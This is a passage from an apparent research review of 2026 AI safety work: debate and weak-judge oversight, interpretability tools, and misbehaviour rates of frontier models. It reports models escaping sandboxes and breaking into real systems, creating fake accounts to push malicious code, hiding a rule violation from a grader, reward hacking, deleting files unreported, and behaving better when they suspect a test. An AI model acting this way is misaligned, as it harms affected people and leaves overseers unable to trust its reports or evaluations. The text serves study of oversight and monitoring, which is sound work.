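A safety team with more money could also run the same overseer many times. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use computing power, provides a yardstick for repeated attempts. If one player makes ten independent attempts and another makes one, the first player has a ten in eleven chance of producing the best attempt. This equals a 400-point Elo lead, so each tenfold increase in compute spent this way gains 400 points.

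If an overseer could gain skill at that rate by increasing its budget, doubling the budget would add about 120 points and raise a 50 percent chance of success to 67 percent. Making up an 800-point gap would take a hundredfold increase. But that rate assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone can recognize the best one, and an overseer that repeats a check will often make the same mistake again.

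Using several models as judges adds little accuracy when they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time and the best panel of three 89.61 percent, though the panel needed three times as many runs. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. Judges that debated one another were slightly less accurate than the best of them alone.

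In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) likewise found no significant gain from increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven. When seven judges from several models discussed a case, their accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent, but discussion did not help seven copies of the same model. This fits the economists' distinction between kinds of effort, since adding judges increases the total effort only if the new ones catch different mistakes.

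### When a critic helps the judge

Debate instead uses the extra effort to have a capable model look for errors on the judge's behalf. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In one of the two conditions, a critic also examined the solution and said whether it agreed.

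The last column below shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

| Strong model and judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | None |
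| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points, within noise |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |

The critic helped in the three pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less themselves once they had a critic to summarize. This pattern is promising but needs more testing, since it comes from only five pairs.

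Where the critic helped, nearly all the benefit came from its first statement. Further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts, and in the programming tests, adding a second advocate did not make up for the lack of a critic. These results support the main lesson of the oversight games, that extra effort helps little unless it gives the overseer an advantage.

The results also complicate what those games imply about the gap. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge with the largest deficit, gained as much as almost any other because it could rely on the stronger model's ability. But the critics in this experiment were free to give honest critiques. A judge that depends on a stronger critic has much less protection if that critic tries to mislead it.

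People seem to benefit from debate as well. Carro and colleagues had human judges read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose the correct one of two answers 41 percent of the time before the debate and 58 percent after it, so they were still wrong about four times in ten. Hearing from a single advocate did not help. Combining the judges' votes by confidence brought accuracy to 65 percent.

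AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after it read the debates. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent, no better than guessing. Very weak judges may be the least able to use debates, even though they need the most help.

A weaker model can still be a useful critic of a cooperative stronger one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40 percent of a set of mathematics competition problems criticized the solutions of a model that solved 72 percent. After revising its work, the stronger model solved 75 percent. The gain is small, equivalent to two more problems out of 60, and the stronger model was not trying to hide its errors.

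In *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), monitors questioned AI agents about their work. Misbehaviour fell by 13 percentage points when the monitors were less capable than the agent and by 27 points when they were more capable, though the comparison doesn't establish that capability caused the difference.

### Training against a weaker judge

Judging a model during training is harder than judging a finished answer, because a model rewarded by a judge gets thousands of chances to learn which bad answers the judge accepts. The result, which researchers call reward hacking, is that the model's reward goes up while its work stays the same or gets worse.

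Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and decided the rewards without seeing the correct answers. In ordinary training, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and the model's accuracy rose and then fell. In debate training, a second copy of the model earned rewards for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

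| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 percent of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. This percentage isn't comparable to OpenAI's, which is measured from the weak supervisor's own performance. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This result is more useful because, on a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

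Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, and the model learned to fool it faster. Letting the solver answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique, although this extra round had made no difference with the normal judge. Extra effort can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge during training, although Elasky and colleagues found that it rarely changed individual verdicts.

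Debate training also needed more steps to reach its peak performance, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. It had to be designed carefully too. Without limits on the length of its critiques, the critic soon learned to win whether or not it was right. Kenton and colleagues think this would usually happen unless developers restrict the players.

Researchers don't yet agree on whether the gap between judge and model or the judge's own quality matters more in training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested 12 combinations of very small models and judges on school mathematics. The better a judge initially was at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less the model eventually fooled it. In one planned comparison, a judge with a larger lead over the model it graded was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead.

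Wang's evidence favours spending on a better judge, but 12 combinations are too few to distinguish between the two explanations. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the model it graded, so they provide little evidence about judges that are far weaker than the models they grade, as people may eventually be.

Most of these experiments used tasks with known answers, so researchers could tell when the overseer was wrong. Safety research often involves judgments with no answer key, such as whether an experiment tests the right thing. In those cases, it may be harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these scalable oversight methods in production. It also found no research on how people could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments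 that automated AI researchers would produce.

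## Interpretability research and its change of goal

Interpretability research tries to understand a model from its internal activity, because someone who sees only the model's answers has to guess what produced them. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which determine what it writes next. If researchers could read these reliably, a small team could find an unwanted aim in a very capable model without having to outwit it.

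The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind both set out to explain fully how a network works. Google DeepMind's team turned away from that goal in 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026.

### Splitting activity into features

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), traces interpretability research back to image models, where researchers found single neurons that responded to cars or to wheels. (A neuron is one of a network's computing units and outputs one number.) Language models seemed messier, because most of their neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

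A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the concepts again. Researchers make and use one in five steps:

1. They run a lot of text through the model and record the activations at one layer, or stage of processing. Call one such list $h$.
2. An encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths, $f_1, f_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero for any given piece of text.
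3. A decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from the few features that are active. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of activations, $d_i$, and the decoder adds up these patterns in proportion to their strengths.
4. Researchers, or an AI system, look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "music that expresses discontent".
5. They turn the feature up or down inside the model to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

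In a common version, training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|, \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. The first term is the error in rebuilding $h$. The second is a charge for using features, which pushes the encoder to use only a few at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge.

When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Features alone don't show how a model reaches an answer, so researchers also trace circuits, the links between features. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

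### The target for 2027

By April 2025, when Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at 3 percent or less. He was still optimistic, partly because of an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others worked out what it was, some of them making good use of interpretability tools.

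Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet that an "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems even in very advanced models, would exist within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist sooner, as early as 2026 or 2027.

He mostly proposed to address the mismatch with more resources. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and he encouraged academics to take it up, since much of the work needs little computing power. He also hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give American companies a one- or two-year lead, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. Anthropic joined a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, according to VentureBeat's *The interpretable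 AI playbook*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a similar case to policymakers. It attributes the estimate of 5 to 10 years to "AI companies", but it cites Amodei's essay, which gives one executive's bet.

### Disappointing results at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models one of its two main goals. In 2025 it tested whether the autoencoders were useful for a practical job, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared them with linear probes in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers set the weights using examples labelled harmful or harmless.

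The team had expected a probe that used only a few sparse autoencoder features to work better on new jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), because it would learn fewer accidental patterns. But the ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and the sparse autoencoder probes did worse. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Sparse autoencoders first looked promising for spotting poor data and misleading correlations, but simple methods did about as well.

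One reason may be that the reconstruction leaves out a lot. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations at a single layer, the model typically predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*). *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately, but that this accuracy was a poor guide to how useful they were as detectors.

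Even the scores for readable features can mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes sparse autoencoders trained on untrained networks with random weights. In many settings, features from these networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. A team could therefore spend more and get better scores without understanding a model any better.

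In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks where it could check the results, and it would no longer try to reverse-engineer whole networks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognizing safety tests, which makes its good behaviour in them less reassuring. Simple steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, did more to address this than complicated methods.

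### Turning activity into text

Anthropic's most promising newer tool describes a model's activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single list of activations and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, approximates the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a good reconstruction and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

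They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both copies are first trained on summaries written by another Claude model, because the verbalizer otherwise produces nonsense. This initial training alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

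A description can score well without being true, so the researchers also tested the descriptions in other ways. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet to complete, whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activations mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

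The tool has also helped in real investigations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before anything in the question pointed to it. This led researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

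In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (shortcuts for repeated code) in a program. It used one anyway and added a line saying it had not. The model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead one.

The tool also picks up signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive coding, though the model never wrote that it was suspicious. They appeared on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The researchers counted a run if any of 50 sampled points showed a sign, so the percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognizes one.

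In another controlled test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. For instance, a made-up research paper in its training data claimed that these systems prefer recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 percent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

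That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 percent of the time. Auditors that could simply search the model's pretraining data often found the made-up paper almost immediately, and the new tool then added nothing. But real unwanted aims may not come from any single document, so a developer can't rely on such a search.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team changed its aims over the past year. The team had mainly pursued a complete account of how models work, which proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Most of this research involves monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its writing, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. The team still does some basic science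 on how models think and generalize. Anthropic researchers also still work on sparse autoencoders, and *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes a version that averages features over a whole turn of conversation.

Capability research is partly why interpretability researchers are in a hurry. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only a model's words will therefore miss more. Anthropic has also had to explain why its models broke into real systems during security tests, and such investigations often depend on knowing what a model was computing when it acted.

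Tools that turn activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the results from May help to explain why:

- The descriptions contain false claims. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Researchers can check such details against the text, but they have no similar check on a claim about the model's reasoning.
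- They also miss things. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the tool found fewer signs of test awareness than the model had written down openly.
- The choice of layer matters. In the audit, a version trained on a later layer picked up individual biases but not the motive that linked them.
- Each list of activations takes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe. Reading every point in a transcript of 10,000 tokens would require 5 million tokens of description, and records of AI agents at work are often longer.

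A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, might not be able to describe the trigger even though a different tool could detect it.

### Whether more money would have produced better explanations

Interpretability is small compared with capability research, but a lack of money may not explain why it fell short of its ambition. It has long been well resourced by the standards of safety research, and it has more conference papers than any other safety topic. No study has compared interpretability teams of different sizes on the same problem, but there is some evidence on the effect of extra compute.

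Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstruction score rises with the logarithm of training steps, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount, as long as the trend continues. The descriptions became more informative over training, but sometimes only slightly. In one test with Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent. The descriptions' rate of false claims stayed about the same, and their writing got worse. More compute would therefore probably not make this method trustworthy.

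Useful experiments can also be cheap. Training the tool on Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. At $3 per chip per hour, that is less than $2,000, excluding staff and the earlier practice stage. Doing the same for the largest models costs far more, and researchers outside the companies can't inspect those models' activations, an obstacle that grants alone wouldn't remove.

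Better ideas can advance interpretability research without much extra compute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the J-lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The original averaged measurements from many points in a text, including some very noisy ones. The new version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. More money could pay more people to look for improvements like this, which is a better reason to fund the field than running the old methods at a larger scale.

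### Whether the problem is too hard

Sparse autoencoders made interpreting models look very hard, because even 30 million features covered only a small part of a medium-sized model, and larger models are more complicated. Recent work on single neurons suggests that part of this difficulty came from the method.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer model, about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

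Results from an older image model support the argument. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent were. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and could broadly understand them all.

The jump from 1.7 to 90 percent exaggerates the progress, because the two studies used different models, tools and standards. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. He also works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, also finds that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they will be active.

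Some support comes from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. So knowing what each neuron does is only a start, and a hidden aim might depend on thousands of neurons that each look harmless.

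If these results hold up, a complete account is less hopeless than it seemed in 2025. They would also weaken the case that the old programme mainly lacked money, because a larger budget would have funded more work on untangling networks when there was little to untangle.

### How far a partial tool can go

Many safety tasks don't require a complete account of a model's internals. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking from an internal signal that accompanies it. The probes are efficient enough to run on a large scale while a model works.

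A probe needs labelled examples of the fault, so someone must already know what to look for. The text tool takes far more resources to run but can suggest a cause that nobody had considered, as it did with the Russian answers. A developer could run probes on everything and save the text tool for suspicious cases. That would make both more useful, though it would still miss any fault that raised no suspicion.

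Using more compute to repeat audits might make up for some of the text tool's unreliability. If each audit finds a hidden motive 13 percent of the time and the audits fail independently, at least one in a set of ten will find it about 75 percent of the time. But the audits, like repeated checks by one overseer, would probably share failures, for instance if they all examined the wrong layer.

Partial tools therefore seem good enough to justify the change of goal, but not to certify that a model is safe. Nanda once thought interpretability could realistically provide highly reliable safeguards, but now argues against that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. If a developer's other checks missed 20 percent of hidden aims and the text tool caught 13 percent of those, the developer would still miss about 17 percent of hidden aims.

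Researchers could test the value of funding directly by planting the same kinds of fault in models of increasing size and giving auditing teams different amounts of staff and compute. If better-funded teams found many more faults without raising more false alarms, lack of money would look like the main obstacle. If even the best-funded teams found fewer faults as the models grew, the tools would be falling behind in a way that money alone could not fix.

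## Misbehaviour rates in the AI models of 2026

If safety research is keeping pace, newer models should misbehave less often. Each new model can do more damage than the last, and people give it more access, so the risk stays constant only if misbehaviour becomes rarer. Developers and outside testers published many misbehaviour rates in 2026, and some fell steeply.

### Anthropic's sandbox tests

A sandbox is a restricted environment that separates an AI agent from files and systems outside its task. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted how often its models used outside credentials or files. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1 percent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). With the sandbox weakened, these rates depend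 mostly on the models' own restraint.

The newer models were at least as good at hacking as the older ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test reported, and Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5. So the sandbox rate fell to about a thirteenth of its former level while hacking ability rose. Nearly all of that fall had happened by Opus 5.5. The last drop, from 3.3 to 3.1 percent, amounts to two scenarios in a thousand and could easily be chance.

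Progress before that was uneven. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a cheating rate of 3.8 percent in computer-use tests with instructions that discouraged cheating, compared with 31.6 percent for the older Opus 4.6. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the later Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model that either Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested. The tests differ, but a good result for one generation didn't guarantee one for the next.

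A model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. Opus 5.5 rarely left the sandbox, but in Anthropic's tests of agents without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview never started sabotaging safety research on its own, but it continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did.

A falling misbehaviour rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. If the rate falls to one thirteenth of its earlier level while agents do thirteen times as much work, the number of incidents stays the same. Work that grows fourfold a year would increase thirteenfold in less than two years.

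### Cheating on ordinary tasks

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models from many developers. One of its 17 tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

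The table combines rates from Gray Swan with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
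| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences in capability don't explain this spread well. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper model, yet it cheats almost as rarely as Astra. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that something in how those two companies train their models matters more than the models' capability.

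General safety effort isn't a good explanation either. Olson's staff count fits the ranking, since it gave OpenAI far more safety workers than xAI, Grok's developer. But Google DeepMind has a well-known safety team, and its models' rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Effort aimed at this specific fault seems the most likely cause, though developers don't publish what they spend on it. They have a commercial reason to fix this fault, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their colleagues' files. A low cheating rate may therefore be weak evidence about faults that customers never notice.

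GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, but an office that gives it 100 tasks like these still has a 55 percent chance of at least one case of cheating, assuming that cheating on one task doesn't make it more or less likely on another.

Measured rates also depend on how closely testers look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis 2026) reports an individual audit of each of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity exercises. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successes involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful ones. Excluding successes that involved cheating lowered the average success rate from 41.5 to 26.1 percent, so missed cheating had also made the models look more capable than they were. Strict warnings greatly reduced cheating overall but increased it in four models.

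Testers also have to define cheating. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat a chess program far stronger than they were. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 36 percent of its games, and the later and more capable o3 cheated in 88 percent. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a similar test in which GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. The instructions said that the test measured "your ability". Once Hoang defined this as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of what testers call cheating is a misunderstanding about the rules.

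Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, although companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A model that cheats in 1 percent of solo runs could therefore cheat far more often in a team.

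### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's low rates came soon after an earlier model did poorly in internal safety tests. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

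Even OpenAI, whose models cheat least in Gray Swan's test, can produce a new model that behaves unacceptably. But OpenAI found the problem before release and acted on it, which is how risk evaluation and capability restraint are supposed to work together.

In those seven weeks, OpenAI may have removed the faults or produced a model that was better at passing its tests. Gray Swan's result favours the first explanation, because OpenAI presumably couldn't train on the private scenarios. But Gray Swan's score measures cheating on tasks, and the reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra included deception more generally.

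### Break-ins during security tests

While these rates were falling, developers learned that some of their models had attacked real organizations. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which the company published on July 30, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

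Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. In all four, the model's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

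Anthropic's first search missed the fourth break-in, which happened in January. The company then widened its search to 481 million records. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. AI let a small team check far more records than people could have read, but only after the harm was done.

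In a separate incident, UK AISI ran a test in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

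Four incidents in 481 million records is limited reassurance, because fewer than 2 percent of those records showed even possible signs of internet access. In AISI's test, which gave the model a hacking task and real targets it could reach, the model overstepped in 21 percent of runs.

All these break-ins involved models older than Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, so they don't contradict the improvement in the sandbox tests, but they show that the kind of misbehaviour those tests measure can also happen outside them. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low, and raised the rating to low after the disclosures. It has kept that rating for Mythos 5.2 despite the better sandbox results, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

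### When a model suspects a test

Newer models did better in a repeat of the UK test under simulated conditions, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, the two explanations are improved training and awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well only when a situation looks like a test, its misbehaviour rate in tests can fall without any change in how it behaves with real users.

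Let $q$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Let $b_s$ be its misbehaviour rate in those runs and $b_u$ its rate in the others. The tester measures

$$r = q\,b_s + (1-q)\,b_u$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 30 percent of tests, the measured rate is 14.3 percent. If its successor suspects 95 percent of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to about 2 percent. The successor still misbehaves 20 percent of the time for a user whose work doesn't look like a test.

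Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic's system card for the model gives a lower figure for test awareness, 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 (cited in cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The two figures may both be right, because Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a concrete choice, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting any differently.

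How much of the improvement must come from better training depends on how many of the sandbox scenarios Mythos 5.2 suspected were tests. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mythos 5 never suspected a test and that suspicion always prevents misbehaviour. If Mythos 5.2 suspected 43 percent of the scenarios, which is Anthropic's figure, suspicion alone would have cut the rate from 39 to 22 percent, and better training must explain much of the fall to 3.1 percent. If it suspected 96 percent, which is AISI's figure, suspicion alone would have cut the rate to 1.6 percent, and better training need not explain any of the fall. To explain the whole fall, suspicion would have to prevent misbehaviour in about 92 percent of scenarios.

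A small experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.)

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
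|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, the older model's misbehaviour rate is almost eight times the newer model's. Without it, the newer model's rate is still lower, but by less than half. That improvement is probably closer to what users would see, although the newer model may have identified the task as a possible test even without the line. peralice calls the comparison very tentative because it covers a single task and the work took only a couple of days.

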